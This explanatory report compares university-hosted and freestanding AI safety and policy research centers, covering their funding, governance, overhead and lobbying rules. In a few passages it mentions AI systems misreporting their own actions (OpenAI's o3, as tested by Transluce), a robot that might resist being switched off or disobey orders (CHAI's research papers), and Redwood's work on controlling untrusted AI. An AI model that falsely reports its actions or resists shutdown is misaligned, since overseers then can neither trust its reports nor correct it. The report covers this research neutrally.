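# University-hosted and freestanding AI research centers founded by philanthropy

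## The two kinds of host and the centers that chose them

Since the mid-2000s, private donors have funded new research centers on artificial intelligence. Some work on AI safety, the technical problem of building systems that do what people intend and cause no serious harm. Others work on AI policy, the choices that governments and companies make about the technology. Some founders based their centers at universities. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, opened the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) there in 2016, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Washington think tank on technology and national security, opened at Georgetown University in 2019. Other founders set up their own charities. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a policy research group, began at the University of Oxford and is now independent.

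A university-hosted center is legally part of its university, which employs its staff, holds its money and can close it. A freestanding nonprofit is a separate legal entity with its own board and executives. Some founders combine the two, either with a separate charity that hires and buys for a university center or with an independent institute whose senior researchers also hold university posts. Donors and founders disagree about which arrangement serves the work best, considering cost, control, whether good people will join, and whether other scientists and government officials will believe the results.

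### What the host controls

CSET is legally part of Georgetown University. The university's database entry, *Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, places it in the Walsh School of Foreign Service. From the outside, though, CSET looks like a separate organization. CSET's *Our Team* lists a financial operations manager, a people operations manager and a director of people and operations alongside the researchers.

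A university-hosted center has no legal existence of its own and cannot own a bank account, so donors pay the university, which holds the funds for the center's use. The Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* (2024), the record of a $275,000 grant for CSET's work, lists the university as the grantee. The center's director usually cannot sign contracts, because that power belongs to university officers. CSET reported that when its main funder increased its support by $42 million, the funder completed the agreements with university officials. The researchers are university employees, subject to the university's pay scales and personnel rules, even when a donor covers their full salaries.

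The university also has final authority over who runs the center. In September 2025 Helen Toner succeeded Dewey Murdick as head of CSET, at first in an interim role. CSET's *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director* (2025) attributes the appointment to the center and names no appointing officer, but the endorsement it includes is from Joel Hellman, dean of the Walsh School. A center's director can hire, plan and speak for the center only because the university has delegated those powers.

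A university can also close a center it hosts. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005 to study humanity's long-term prospects. According to the institute, it closed on 16 April 2024 after the Faculty of Philosophy declined to renew its staff's contracts.

GovAI's *Team* describes it as a 501(c)(3) organization, the standard US form of tax-exempt charity, with an English subsidiary that is a company limited by guarantee (a common form for British nonprofits, with no shareholders). GovAI employs its own staff, including a general counsel, and signs its own leases. Its board can appoint and dismiss the executive director. It can also dissolve the organization, though charity law then requires the remaining assets to go to other charitable purposes.

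GovAI is legally separate from universities, but three of its four directors work at them: Jeffrey Ding at George Washington University, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh at Cambridge, and Toner, who runs CSET. The fourth, Tasha McCauley, is a technology entrepreneur.

Besides these formal powers, a donor who supplies most of a center's income has informal power under either kind of host. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has funded most of the centers discussed here. It had no right to choose CSET's director, but it warned in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* (2019) that it would have to reconsider its support if the founding director, Jason Matheny, left. A freestanding nonprofit with one dominant donor faces the same pressure, and it has no university to cover its payroll for a few months if the money stops.

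### Fiscal sponsors

A new group can operate without a university or its own legal entity by using a fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that receives money and employs staff on the group's behalf. The sponsor shares its tax status and administrative services with the group, often for a percentage of the money it handles, and takes on legal responsibility for what the group does.

GovAI used a sponsor. Its *Conflict of Interest* policy from that period names the sponsor as Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several projects linked to effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources). Ben Garfinkel, GovAI's director, made the final decisions inside the organization, but Effective Ventures' trustees held authority over it. GovAI had also promised to follow its advisory board's recommendations, which were not yet binding, and it planned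 for the advisers to take over from the trustees once it had registered as a charity.

This explains why GovAI's own dates appear to conflict. Its website says it became an independent nonprofit in 2021, but its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) calls 2025 its "first full year as an independent organization". The group left Oxford in 2021 and spent the next few years under the sponsor, so it would have become fully independent in law at some point in 2024. A researcher who stayed throughout worked for a university, then a sponsor's project, then a charity with its own board, in much the same field and with many of the same colleagues.

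### Grants, gifts and overhead

A university that accepts a research grant names a principal investigator, usually a faculty member, who answers to the university and the funder for the work. CHAI's founding grant went to Berkeley, with Russell in the lead. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* names seven co-principal investigators and collaborators at Berkeley, Cornell and the University of Michigan. Many universities allow only people with certain kinds of appointment to be principal investigators, so a researcher without a faculty post may need a professor's name on the application. A freestanding nonprofit can put anyone in charge of a project if the funder agrees.

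Grants and gifts differ in what the recipient owes afterwards. A grant normally pays for specified work over a fixed period, with a budget and reports, and the funder may want unspent money back. The donor of a gift can restrict its purpose, for instance to a named center, but does not buy a set of deliverables. Universities tend to handle grants through the office for sponsored research and gifts through the fundraising office. The University of Cambridge's page *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk* invites gifts to that center from the public by card or direct debit and refers larger donors to the head of development for arts and humanities.

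Funders use "gift" and "grant" loosely. Open Philanthropy's database describes $775,000 for a robotics and AI laboratory at Berkeley as a gift, and $2,587,634 over three years for computing at another Berkeley laboratory as a grant. It defines neither term. The conditions depend on the agreement and on how the university classifies the money, so the label on a funder's website does not reliably indicate them. The university's classification matters because universities commonly charge much less overhead on gifts than on grants.

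Overhead, or indirect costs, is the charge on a grant for buildings, administration and services. Universities usually express it as a percentage of the direct research costs, and readers often mistake it for a percentage of the whole grant. If a grant of size *A* carries overhead at rate *r*, the sum left for research is *A* / (1 + *r*). At an illustrative rate of 60 percent, a $1 million grant pays for $625,000 of research and $375,000 of overhead, so the charge takes 37.5 percent of the total. (Real rates often exempt some items, such as large equipment, which lowers the effective charge.)

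Freestanding nonprofits have the same kinds of expense but pay the bills themselves. GovAI spent $11.9 million in 2025, about 60 percent of it on staff, including its operations team. About 20 percent went to premises and equipment, including the one-off cost of fitting out a London office. The rest went to lawyers, accountants, other contractors, events and travel. None of these figures is directly comparable to a university's quoted overhead rate, because GovAI's staff costs cover both researchers and administrators, and its office costs include things that a university might charge as direct costs.

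### Faculty governance and academic freedom

Under faculty governance, academic staff make, or share in making, decisions about appointments, programs and units, so a university center's director answers to colleagues as well as to administrators. The university can also reorganize the larger body around a center. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which studies threats of human extinction and civilizational collapse, now belongs to an Institute for Technology and Humanity that Cambridge launched in 2023, according to CSER's *About us*. The institute also houses two centers on AI. Freestanding nonprofits have no faculty to consult, and their small boards can make decisions much faster than a university committee might.

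Academic freedom protects scholars' freedom to choose their research questions and publish their findings without interference from employers, donors or governments. Most of this protection comes from tenure, because a university cannot easily dismiss a tenured professor for an unwelcome paper. Much of the staff at donor-funded centers works on fixed-term contracts. These researchers may formally have the same freedom, but the university can end their employment by not renewing their contracts.

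A center's good practices can resemble academic freedom without being the same thing. Toner has said that CSET has no house view and that its researchers can disagree even on contentious subjects. GovAI, while under its sponsor, wrote a policy of refusing donations from for-profit organizations and asking staff with conflicts of interest to recuse themselves from decisions. Both practices protect honest work, but a later director or board could end them without breaking any promise to an individual scholar.

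### Ten centers

The table below covers four university-hosted centers and six freestanding nonprofits. This report has not yet described five of the nonprofits in detail. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) began as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and predates the wave of such centers. Redwood Research runs experiments on how to keep AI systems under control when their developers cannot trust them. METR measures what AI systems can do on their own. FAR.AI does technical safety research and brings researchers together. LawZero is a Montreal laboratory that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched to build safer kinds of AI.

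*10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop* (2026), an invitation to about 250 people for a meeting in June 2026, shows that CHAI is still active. The 2026 website of the Institute for Technology and Humanity lists CSER as one of the institute's three centers. The entries for MIRI, FAR.AI and LawZero give their status in 2025 and do not confirm it for late 2026.

| Center | Founded | Host | First large funder | Status in late 2026 |
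|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHAI | 2016 | University of California, Berkeley | Open Philanthropy | Active |
| CSET | 2019 | Georgetown University | Open Philanthropy | Active; Toner is executive director |
| Future of Humanity Institute | 2005 | University of Oxford | James Martin, through the Oxford school that bore his name | Closed in April 2024 |
| CSER | 2012 | University of Cambridge | Jaan Tallinn (seed money) | Active, inside a larger institute |
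| GovAI | 2018 | Oxford until 2021, then a fiscal sponsor, now freestanding | Open Philanthropy | Active |
| MIRI | 2000 | Freestanding | Brian and Sabine Atkins, later Peter Thiel | Active in 2025 |
| Redwood Research | 2021 | Freestanding | Open Philanthropy | Active |
| METR | 2022 | Part of the Alignment Research Center, another nonprofit, until 2023; now freestanding | The Audacious Project, after independence | Active |
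| FAR.AI | 2022 | Freestanding | Open Philanthropy | Active in 2025 |
| LawZero | 2025 | Freestanding | Several at once, among them Tallinn and Open Philanthropy | Active in 2025 |

The founding years depend on what counts as the start. The astronomer Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, started CSER in 2012, but its first postdoctoral researchers arrived only in September 2015. GovAI's website gives 2018, while its annual report for 2025 counts ten years, apparently from a forerunner at Yale that began in 2016. Estimates of a center's output per year therefore differ considerably depending on which date is used.

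### The selection effect

In the table, one university center has closed and the freestanding groups are still operating. Founders did not choose their hosts at random, so this difference may be a selection effect, meaning that it comes from who founded the centers, when and in what field, rather than from their hosts.

CSET at Georgetown grew to more than 50 full-time staff within a few years, and FHI at Oxford closed, but the two centers differed in field, founder, date and budget as well as in university. CSET is a policy center in Washington that opened in 2019 with $55 million promised over five years, and its founding director had run the research agency of the US intelligence community. FHI was a philosophy-led institute that a philosopher started in 2005 for an initial term of three years. Any of these differences could have produced much of the gap in size, so comparing the centers'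 results does not show which university is the better host.

The same difficulty affects comparisons between university centers and freestanding nonprofits, perhaps more severely, because founders tend to choose the host that is open to them. Russell was already a senior professor at Berkeley, with research money from the US military's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency and others, before Open Philanthropy funded CHAI. The founders of Redwood Research held no professorships. If CHAI produces more or fewer conference papers per researcher than Redwood, the reason may be the habits and ambitions that its people had before either organization existed.

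A group that changes hosts offers a better comparison, since the subject and at least some of the people stay the same. GovAI, which left Oxford, is the obvious candidate. Its spending nearly doubled in 2025, and applications for its fellowships rose from 9,700 to 18,000. But demand for AI policy expertise also grew enormously between its departure and 2025. GovAI might have grown at Oxford too, though more slowly, and we can't measure the difference because no comparable part of the group stayed there.

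## The case for a university host

The selection effect makes the centers' results hard to compare, but donors had to pick hosts before any results existed. In August 2016, when Open Philanthropy recommended $5,555,550 over five years to launch CHAI, it explained why it wanted an academic center.

Open Philanthropy expected the center to make it much easier for researchers who were curious about AI safety to discuss and learn about it, and hoped that some would then make careers in it. Researchers already working on the subject might get more time for it and do better work. Open Philanthropy also hoped that a well-funded center at a major university would "solidify the place of this work" within machine learning and artificial intelligence.

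Philanthropists can pay for research time with or without a university, and may get more of it at a freestanding nonprofit, because professors also teach and sit on committees. The hopes about newcomers and the subject's place in machine learning depend much more on the university. A Berkeley graduate student can attend a seminar down the corridor without applying for anything, and computer scientists are likely to notice what a leading department in their field teaches.

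Open Philanthropy also made a historical argument. An unfinished investigation of field-building had given it the impression that new academic centers were a very common part of successful philanthropic efforts to build fields. It named none of those efforts and did not say how common new centers were in failed ones. If they were just as common there, this history would not be evidence that centers help a new field succeed. Open Philanthropy also did not compare academic centers with independent institutes.

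### How a university center builds a field

A tenured professor can keep working on an unfashionable subject after a grant runs out. A professorship usually also carries the right to supervise doctoral students and lead grants. CHAI's founding grant named professors who already had posts, so the center could open without hiring senior scientists. Four years later, the *CHAI 2020 Progress Report* (Russell, 2020) listed nine faculty investigators and 18 affiliate faculty, but only five staff. A nonprofit can pay a senior scientist as much or more, but it cannot offer tenure, and someone who gives up a professorship to join it may not get another.

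Professors help choose doctoral students. People apply to Berkeley's computer science program for its strength across AI, so a safety center there can recruit students who had never heard of it. CHAI is well placed to do this because it is part of the Berkeley AI Research Lab, as Russell explained in *Progress Report* (2023). A freestanding nonprofit cannot admit doctoral students. It can run internships and fellowships, but these probably attract people who already care about AI safety.

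A doctoral student spends about five years on one line of work and needs a supervisor who accepts the topic, so the field needs problems of a suitable size. CHAI found such problems in the assistance game, a mathematical model of a person and a robot. The robot tries to satisfy the person's preferences but has to infer them from what the person does. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, then a doctoral student, published the original version with Russell, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan in 2016.

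Papers on variants followed. One was about whether such a robot would let a person switch it off. It would if it took the person's decision as evidence of what was best, but it could still resist if it was wrongly certain of the person's preferences. Another was about when a robot does better by disobeying an order, and a third was about how it should act when its designer's stated objective is only a rough guide to the real one. Each question was small enough for one conference paper, and a few together could fill a thesis.

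Researchers outside a university could have written any of these papers. But a doctoral program gives a beginner several years to learn on the job, and few other employers do. Open Philanthropy paid for this stage directly in November 2019, with $200,000 over two years for research by graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. The record is in Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)*. (Good Ventures is a foundation that has paid for many of the grants Open Philanthropy recommended.)

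A university can award degrees, which an ordinary research charity cannot. Computer science departments rarely appoint professors without a doctorate, so the degree lets graduates compete for faculty jobs elsewhere. Founders Pledge's *Center for Human-Compatible AI*, an assessment written for donors, lists Stanford, Princeton and MIT among the places where CHAI alumni have accepted positions.

A graduate who becomes a professor can also take doctoral students, so a field can grow without its original donor. If each professor trains *n* students over a career and a fraction *p* of them become professors in the same subject, each generation has *np* times as many professors as the last. With ten students per professor, the number of professors doubles each generation if one in five students does so and halves if only one in twenty does. CHAI is too young for anyone to estimate *p* with much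 confidence.

Even the doubling would be slow. A student who started in 2017 would have finished around 2022 and, after a year or two of postdoctoral work, might see their first student graduate around 2029. This part of the case should therefore appeal much more to donors who expect AI safety to need decades of work than to those who think the important decisions will come within a few years.

Courses work faster and reach students who will never join the center. In spring 2020, Russell and professors of economics and philosophy taught a graduate course on how to make decisions on behalf of many people at once, a problem economists and philosophers have studied far longer than computer scientists have. A nonprofit can run a reading group on the same material, but it cannot give degree credit or draw on a philosophy department's faculty.

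Russell also said that CHAI aimed most of its papers at the most selective mainstream conferences in AI, machine learning and robotics, because he wanted its approach to become normal there rather than stay within a small community of safety researchers. He believed the papers had helped make AI safety respectable. But he was judging a center he directed, and the same conferences also accept papers from companies and nonprofits.

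### The 2016 forecast and CHAI's renewal

When Open Philanthropy made the founding grant, it recorded a forecast of a 50 percent chance that in two years CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year and that at least one of the funder's technical advisors would consider the center's reputation in the field reasonably good.

The grant averaged $1.11 million a year, so to meet the spending target CHAI needed other money or had to use up the grant early. Russell had research funds from sources including the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, and the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity. Most of that money was committed or soon would be. He had applied to the US National Science Foundation for roughly $7 million to $10 million over ten years, but competition for those awards was strong. Open Philanthropy knew of no other funder likely to give a substantial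 sum soon.

CHAI spent about $1.45 million in 2018 and $2 million in 2019, so it seems to have reached the target about a year late. The forecast required both conditions to hold, so on these figures it failed regardless of what the advisors thought of CHAI's reputation. Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published its own judgment of whether the forecast came true. In a later post on its forecasting record, it said that the person who made a forecast usually scored it too, and it warned of bias in the data.

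One miss at 50 percent is almost no evidence about the forecaster's skill. It also doesn't show that CHAI was failing, because spending is a poor measure of a university center's size. New doctoral students usually arrive once a year, and the university pays much of the professors' salaries from other funds, so CHAI could add a good deal of research capacity without adding much to its own budget. Still, CHAI grew more slowly than Russell, its founder, had hoped. He had thought a fully funded center could eventually spend about $7 million a year, but CHAI spent about $1.65 million in 2020, during the pandemic.

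The funder was satisfied enough with CHAI to renew its support. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* records $11,955,246 over five years to expand CHAI's research and student training. The amount was last changed in April 2024, so it may differ from the sum first agreed. At $2.39 million a year, the renewal alone exceeded the spending level in the 2016 forecast. It is weaker evidence of CHAI's success than a large grant from a new funder would have been, because Open Philanthropy had helped create the center it was judging.

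### Why CSET went to Georgetown

Open Philanthropy made a different case for CSET, based mostly on people. In January 2019 it recommended $55 million over five years, about ten times as much per year as CHAI's founding grant. After speaking with leaders in defense, intelligence and policymaking, it concluded that they respected Matheny and considered him well informed. It thought nobody else combined his government experience with the same concern about the risks of new technologies, and it praised the team he had assembled.

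One of CSET's main goals was to train staff, students, faculty and affiliates for important policy roles, which suits a university. But Open Philanthropy did not say why it preferred Georgetown to another university or an independent think tank. Two members of the founding team had ties to Georgetown. Ben Buchanan taught at its Walsh School of Foreign Service, and William Hannas, a former CIA analyst of Chinese science, had once been an assistant professor of Chinese there.

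In a podcast interview six months after the grant, Toner, then CSET's director of strategy, named three things that had got CSET off the ground (transcript in Wiblin and Harris, 2019, *Helen Toner on the new 30-person research group in DC*). The most important was demand in Washington for a better understanding of AI, and another was Matheny's willingness to lead. The third was Georgetown, which had a strong reputation in Washington for work on security, experts in many related subjects, and connections to decision-makers. The dean of the School of Foreign Service was also keen, and all this made it "much, much easier for us to get started".

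She added that Georgetown's name gave the new group stability and credibility, which reassured people who were thinking of joining while the group was still deciding what to do. An independent think tank would have had to earn that trust through its own record, which it would not have had in its first year.

Georgetown had its own reasons to host CSET. In an article on the 2021 funding, The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper, quoted Hellman, the dean, as saying that CSET was doing exactly what his school thought critical for the future. A dean who considers a center's subject central to his school gives the center some protection against closure, at least while he remains dean.

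Students helped with the work. According to Murdick, more than 70 research assistants from the School of Foreign Service had supported CSET's reports by then. But the doctoral route that matters so much at CHAI has only a small part here. Wiblin and Harris recorded Toner's description of a typical research fellow as someone who already had a graduate degree and a couple of years of research experience. CSET hired people whom other institutions had trained and gave current students a start as assistants. The shorter route suits policy work, where a master's degree is often enough. (Toner herself was about to begin a master's in security studies at Georgetown.)

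Open Philanthropy increased its support in 2021. Good Ventures lists $8 million in January, and its *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* lists a further $38.92 million over three years. CSET and the student newspaper both reported the second amount as $42 million.

| Date | Center | Amount | Term | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | CHAI | $5,555,550 | 5 years | $1.11 million |
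| November 2019 | CHAI | $200,000 | 2 years | $0.10 million |
| January 2021 | CHAI | $11,955,246 | 5 years | $2.39 million |
| January 2019 | CSET | $55,000,000 | 5 years | $11.00 million |
| January 2021 | CSET | $8,000,000 | Not given | Not given |
| August 2021 | CSET | $38,920,000 | 3 years | $12.97 million |

### Founders and hosts

A skeptic could still credit these benefits to Russell and Matheny rather than to Berkeley and Georgetown. Open Philanthropy's own reasoning lends support to this view. In 2016 it said that it knew of no comparably senior mainstream academic who was as focused on the risks of advanced AI as Russell, and that supporting his work in general was likely to do good. Some of the achievements CHAI lists are also Russell's own. He and Peter Norvig wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which Russell said almost 1,500 universities used. Its fourth edition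 covers the risks of machines with fixed objectives at length, but the book is decades older than CHAI, and he could have revised it while working anywhere.

Jordan Schneider, the host of ChinaTalk, made a similar argument about Matheny in the 2025 interview *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET*. He suggested that CSET exists only because of Matheny. He thought the funders had paid no attention to the security risks of China's progress in AI until someone they trusted persuaded them. Toner did not take up the point. Her 2019 account doesn't separate the influence of CSET's affiliations from that of its people either. Wiblin asked her in a single question whether CSET's prestigious affiliations and experienced people had made hiring and fundraising easier, and she agreed.

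Matheny's departure provides a partial test. He was still in charge at the time of the January 2021 grant and left for the White House that spring. Open Philanthropy had warned about his departure but still recommended the $38.92 million that August, and CSET has since had two more leaders. So by 2021 the center no longer depended on its founder, but this does not show that Georgetown was the reason. An independent think tank with $55 million and an experienced staff might have survived the change just as well. CHAI has not faced the same test, since Russell was still its faculty director in the 2023 report.

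Defenders of the university host can reply that such founders already held university posts or wanted them, so the donor could not have had the same person in a different setting. This reply is strong in Russell's case, because he held a chair at Berkeley and would probably have given a freestanding nonprofit little or none of his time. He could have taken his reputation to a new charity, but not the right to supervise Berkeley's doctoral students, so training new researchers required both him and the university.

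This reply supports funding a willing professor at the university where they already work, but it gives a donor much less reason to place a new group at a university where its founder has no post.

Matheny was closer to that second situation, since he came from government and had no professorship to protect. Toner spoke of having been able to "find Georgetown as an institutional home", which suggests that the team looked for a host and valued what Georgetown offered. She did not say which other hosts they considered, or whether they considered having none.

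## The case for a freestanding nonprofit

Matheny's team looked for a university, but other founders set up charities even though they already worked at a university or had recently trained at one. Yoshua Bengio is a professor at the Université de Montréal, Jacob Steinhardt is an associate professor at Berkeley, and Adam Gleave wrote his doctorate at Berkeley under Russell. Of the three, only Gleave's organization has given a reason that directly concerns universities. Bengio and Steinhardt explained why safety research should happen outside AI companies, but that could also mean doing it at a university.

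### The founders' stated reasons

FAR.AI began in July 2022 as the Fund for Alignment Research. In an early recruitment post, it explained that many academic and independent researchers wanted more collaborators but often had no institution or hiring process for taking them on. By late 2023 its argument was about scale. According to *What's New at FAR.AI* (2023), the group chose research agendas that were too large for individual academics and did not suit companies' interests. The show notes for an interview that autumn, AGI Show's *Scaling AI safety research w/ Adam Gleave (CEO, FAR AI)*, make the same point about resources.

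A professor's group consists largely of doctoral students, who each need results for their own thesis, so it is hard to put six of them on one large piece of software for two years. FAR.AI could hire engineers for such work, and it built its own computing cluster. But it was comparing itself with individual academics. A university center with CSET's money can hire engineers too, so this argument for a freestanding nonprofit is much stronger against an ordinary professor's lab than against a large center.

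Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025 with roughly $30 million, according to Axios' *AI pioneer Bengio launches $30M nonprofit to rethink safety* (2025). Its researchers, more than 15 at the launch, are working on what Bengio calls Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. It could estimate whether another AI's proposed action was likely to cause harm, and block the action if so. LawZero (2025) said it became a nonprofit to insulate itself from market and government pressures. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio wrote that he wanted to put safety ahead of commercial imperatives. Neither announcement discussed a university host.

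Market pressure explains why LawZero is not a company. The Decoder's *Yoshua Bengio launches LawZero to develop safe AI systems* reports that Bengio doubts commercial labs such as OpenAI will keep to their original missions. But market pressure does much less to explain why LawZero is not part of the Université de Montréal. Government pressure is a more plausible explanation, since Quebec's universities depend heavily on public money, though LawZero did not make that argument.

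Bengio also didn't have to give up his professorship to start a nonprofit. Fortune (2026) still described him as a professor seven months after the launch. But in September 2025 he handed over the scientific leadership of Mila, the Montreal AI institute he founded, to Hugo Larochelle (The Logic, 2025).

Steinhardt and Sarah Schwettmann launched Transluce in October 2024 to build tools that use AI to examine other AI systems. In their founding letter, they argued that companies have a conflict of interest when they judge the safety of their own products, so outsiders need open tools that anyone can check. They did not say why Berkeley or MIT could not house this work. Both kept university ties. The conference biography *Jacob STEINHARDT*, from SCAI, lists his Berkeley post alongside his job as Transluce's chief executive, and *Sarah Schwettmann*, a profile from the safety research training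 program MATS, lists her as a research scientist at MIT.

Their later fundraising suggests a practical reason. Transluce's *Fund scalable democratic oversight of AI*, an appeal toward an $11 million target for the year, allocated 60 percent of the money to existing research. That included more engineers, a tenfold increase in the computing budget and a dedicated infrastructure team, which few university groups have.

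Geoffrey Irving's case is different because he came from government. In *Reflections on AISI* (May 2026), he announced that he was leaving the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), where he was chief scientist, and would start a nonprofit for research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend). He was leaving for family reasons, to return to the San Francisco Bay Area. He wrote that he had once thought most of the safety work he wanted to do belonged inside AI companies, but had come to think that the companies were trying too narrow a range of approaches.

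The new organization, Resolution, launched as Sequent and changed its name two weeks later. In the launch post, its founders treated joining an AI company as the natural alternative and rejected it for two reasons. If they found only obstacles to making advanced AI safe, they "might need to yell", which is easier from outside. They also feared that a company would draw them into the same few lines of research as everyone else there. They did not consider a university as an option, although one of them, the mathematician Daniel Murfet, had given up tenure. MATS's *Daniel Murfet (Dan)* says he left the University of Melbourne in early 2025, when he joined Timaeus, another safety nonprofit, but gives no reason.

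The founders have made only part of the case against a university host, and the rest depends on what their organizations can do.

### Decisions that stay in the building

Pay is the simplest example. An exception to a university's pay scale needs approval from people who must also consider everyone else on the same grade. At a nonprofit, the board approves a budget and the executive makes an offer. US tax law forbids a charity to pay its insiders more than is reasonable for the work, but a board can justify a salary by citing what companies pay for similar jobs. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* promises pay well above academic and nonprofit norms, though without the equity that leading AI companies offer. A job-board copy of a Transluce advertisement gives a range of $250,000 to $500,000 for a researcher.

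Confidentiality agreements matter most to groups that test AI systems before release, because a company will usually share an unreleased model only with people who agree to keep some of what they see confidential. A nonprofit's executive can sign such an agreement once a lawyer has read it, but a university's contracts office will resist any clause that lets a company block publication. It resists partly on principle and partly because US export-control rules largely exempt research that the university is free to publish, and a company's veto could end that exemption.

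Transluce tested OpenAI's o3 model before its release and found that o3 persistently claimed to have taken actions it had not taken. University researchers could have run the same tests only after the public release. Resolution expects that developers will keep some of the most advanced models from wide release for long periods and may refuse to share them with outsiders who have not invested heavily in security. A large organization can spread the cost of that security over many projects.

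An executive can also end a project that isn't working and move its staff to another one the following week, whereas a professor who abandons a project may leave a student with an unfinished thesis. FAR.AI's method depends on this flexibility, since it tries many directions and expands those that look promising. But the type of grant matters as much as the host. Open Philanthropy's *FAR AI — General Support (2022)* records $625,000 that FAR.AI could spend as it saw fit, while a later grant of $2.4 million was for the expenses of particular alignment projects. A nonprofit that relies on project grants has less freedom to change direction than its legal form suggests.

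Freestanding nonprofits can publish without journals. Transluce put its o3 findings online without waiting for reviewers, and Resolution plans to publish openly and quickly after checking whether a result could be misused. This is a smaller advantage than it looks, because university researchers post unreviewed papers too. The difference is that researchers who want a professorship also need publications that a hiring committee will count. FAR.AI still submitted its work to leading conferences, and 13 of its papers had appeared by the end of 2023.

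Coefficient Giving confirmed Resolution's first large grant, of $160 million, six weeks after the first conversation. Of that, $108 million is a base and $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. The total is about nine times the combined value of the three grants to CHAI described earlier. Much of that speed came from the funder, which could have decided just as fast about a university center, but a university would then have had to negotiate and accept the money before anyone could spend it.

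### The price of independence

In December 2023 FAR.AI had the equivalent of 11.5 full-time staff. Five were technical researchers and engineers. The rest were the chief executive, the chief operating officer, three people in operations and one and a half in communications. The operations team spent some of its time on conferences and a shared office for about 40 people, so these proportions overstate the staff needed to support five researchers. Still, a professor with five researchers would not normally need to employ anyone to run payroll. FAR.AI has since added a head of finance, listed on *FAR.AI is an AI security research and adoption non-profit*.

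Money does not solve this immediately. After the $160 million grant, Resolution was still advertising in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445* for a chief operating officer or operational co-founder. LawZero had an easier start because Mila, a nonprofit, incubated it and then became its operating partner. Most new charities have no such support and must find accountants, lawyers and insurance while also trying to hire scientists.

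A freestanding nonprofit cannot award degrees either, so it depends on other institutions to train its staff. Gleave, for example, was part of CHAI during his doctorate, on a fellowship from Open Philanthropy, according to Foresight Institute's *Adam Gleave*. Resolution aims to employ 40 to 80 people within two years but does not plan to recruit researchers who still need substantial mentoring. Its founders acknowledged that this might reduce opportunities for early-career researchers, and that competing for experienced ones might worsen a shortage that already holds up new organizations. If every donor followed Coefficient Giving's example with Resolution and nobody paid for training, the supply of experienced researchers would eventually shrink.

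A freestanding nonprofit may have few people who can overrule its executive. The board may be small and the executive may sit on it, as Gleave does, according to *Meet the people behind FAR.AI*. At Resolution, research directors will have wide freedom within their own areas, but they will all report to Irving. This structure speeds up decisions, including bad ones, and an unhappy researcher has no dean or faculty senate to appeal to.

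Freestanding centers also often have few donors. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder at the start, though LawZero had at least five donors during its incubation. Transluce earns about 20 percent of its funding and hopes to become a sustainable business, which would reduce its dependence on philanthropy. But Anthropic and Google DeepMind use its software, and it evaluates AI companies' models. If those companies came to supply much of its income, it would have a version of the conflict of interest its founders set out to avoid.

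Resolution may face this in a less obvious way. Its founders expect large new donations to AI safety from the OpenAI Foundation and from people who become rich when Anthropic sells shares to the public. They hope to raise more money from a mixture of sources. An organization that wants to be free to speak out loudly about AI companies could end up relying on donors whose wealth depends on those companies. Universities take such money too, but they can more easily withstand the loss of any one donor.

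### How much a charity may lobby

US tax law treats a private university such as Georgetown and an independent research charity almost alike on lobbying. Both are normally 501(c)(3) organizations, which may not support or oppose candidates for office. They may lobby, which in tax law means trying to influence legislation by urging lawmakers to support or oppose it, or by urging the public to contact lawmakers. Lobbying must not be a "substantial part" of what the organization does, but Congress never defined that phrase as a percentage.

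Most charities can opt for a clearer rule, section 501(h) of the tax code, which sets a limit based on annual spending. The limit is 20 percent of the first $500,000, 15 percent of the next $500,000, 10 percent of the next $500,000 and 5 percent of anything beyond that, up to $1 million in all. For a charity that spends *E* dollars a year, with *E* between $1.5 million and $17 million, the limit is

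$225,000 + 0.05 × (*E* − $1,500,000).

A US charity that spent $11 million in a year, the sum Transluce hoped to raise, could put $700,000 of it into lobbying. At most a quarter of that limit, $175,000, could go toward appeals to the public. A charity that exceeds its limit pays a 25 percent tax on the excess, and one that exceeds it by more than half over a four-year period can lose its tax exemption.

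A university center cannot choose this rule by itself. The university would have to choose it, and the $1 million ceiling would then cover the whole institution, including the medical school and the student aid office. For a university that spends $2 billion a year, that is 0.05 percent of its budget, so large universities have good reason to stay with the vaguer test. They also tend to have a government relations office that decides which bills the university supports, so a center's director may be unable to endorse a bill in the university's name even when the law would allow it. At a public university such as Berkeley, state rules on the use of public resources also apply.

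None of this matters much for most policy research, because the tax definition of lobbying excludes nonpartisan analysis that sets out the facts fully and fairly, even if it reaches a firm conclusion on a bill. It also excludes technical advice that a legislative committee has requested in writing, and comments to agencies on proposed regulations. CSET can therefore do a great deal in Washington without lobbying under this definition.

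A group that wants to campaign for particular laws has more reason to be independent. It can set its own lobbying budget, and it can also create a sister organization of another type, a 501(c)(4), which may lobby without a ceiling but whose donors get no charitable deduction. Its funders still face a limit, since a private foundation may not earmark a grant for lobbying at either kind of host. (LawZero is in Montreal, where Canadian law governs a charity's political work.)

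### A doctorate that begins in 2027

Irving's strongest reason for hurry is that he thinks very powerful AI may arrive soon. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, he stood by his earlier statement that the most likely time for superintelligence to arrive was within two or three years, though he accepted that it could take ten. A student who begins a doctorate in autumn 2027 will finish around 2032 or 2033, which is probably too late on his view.

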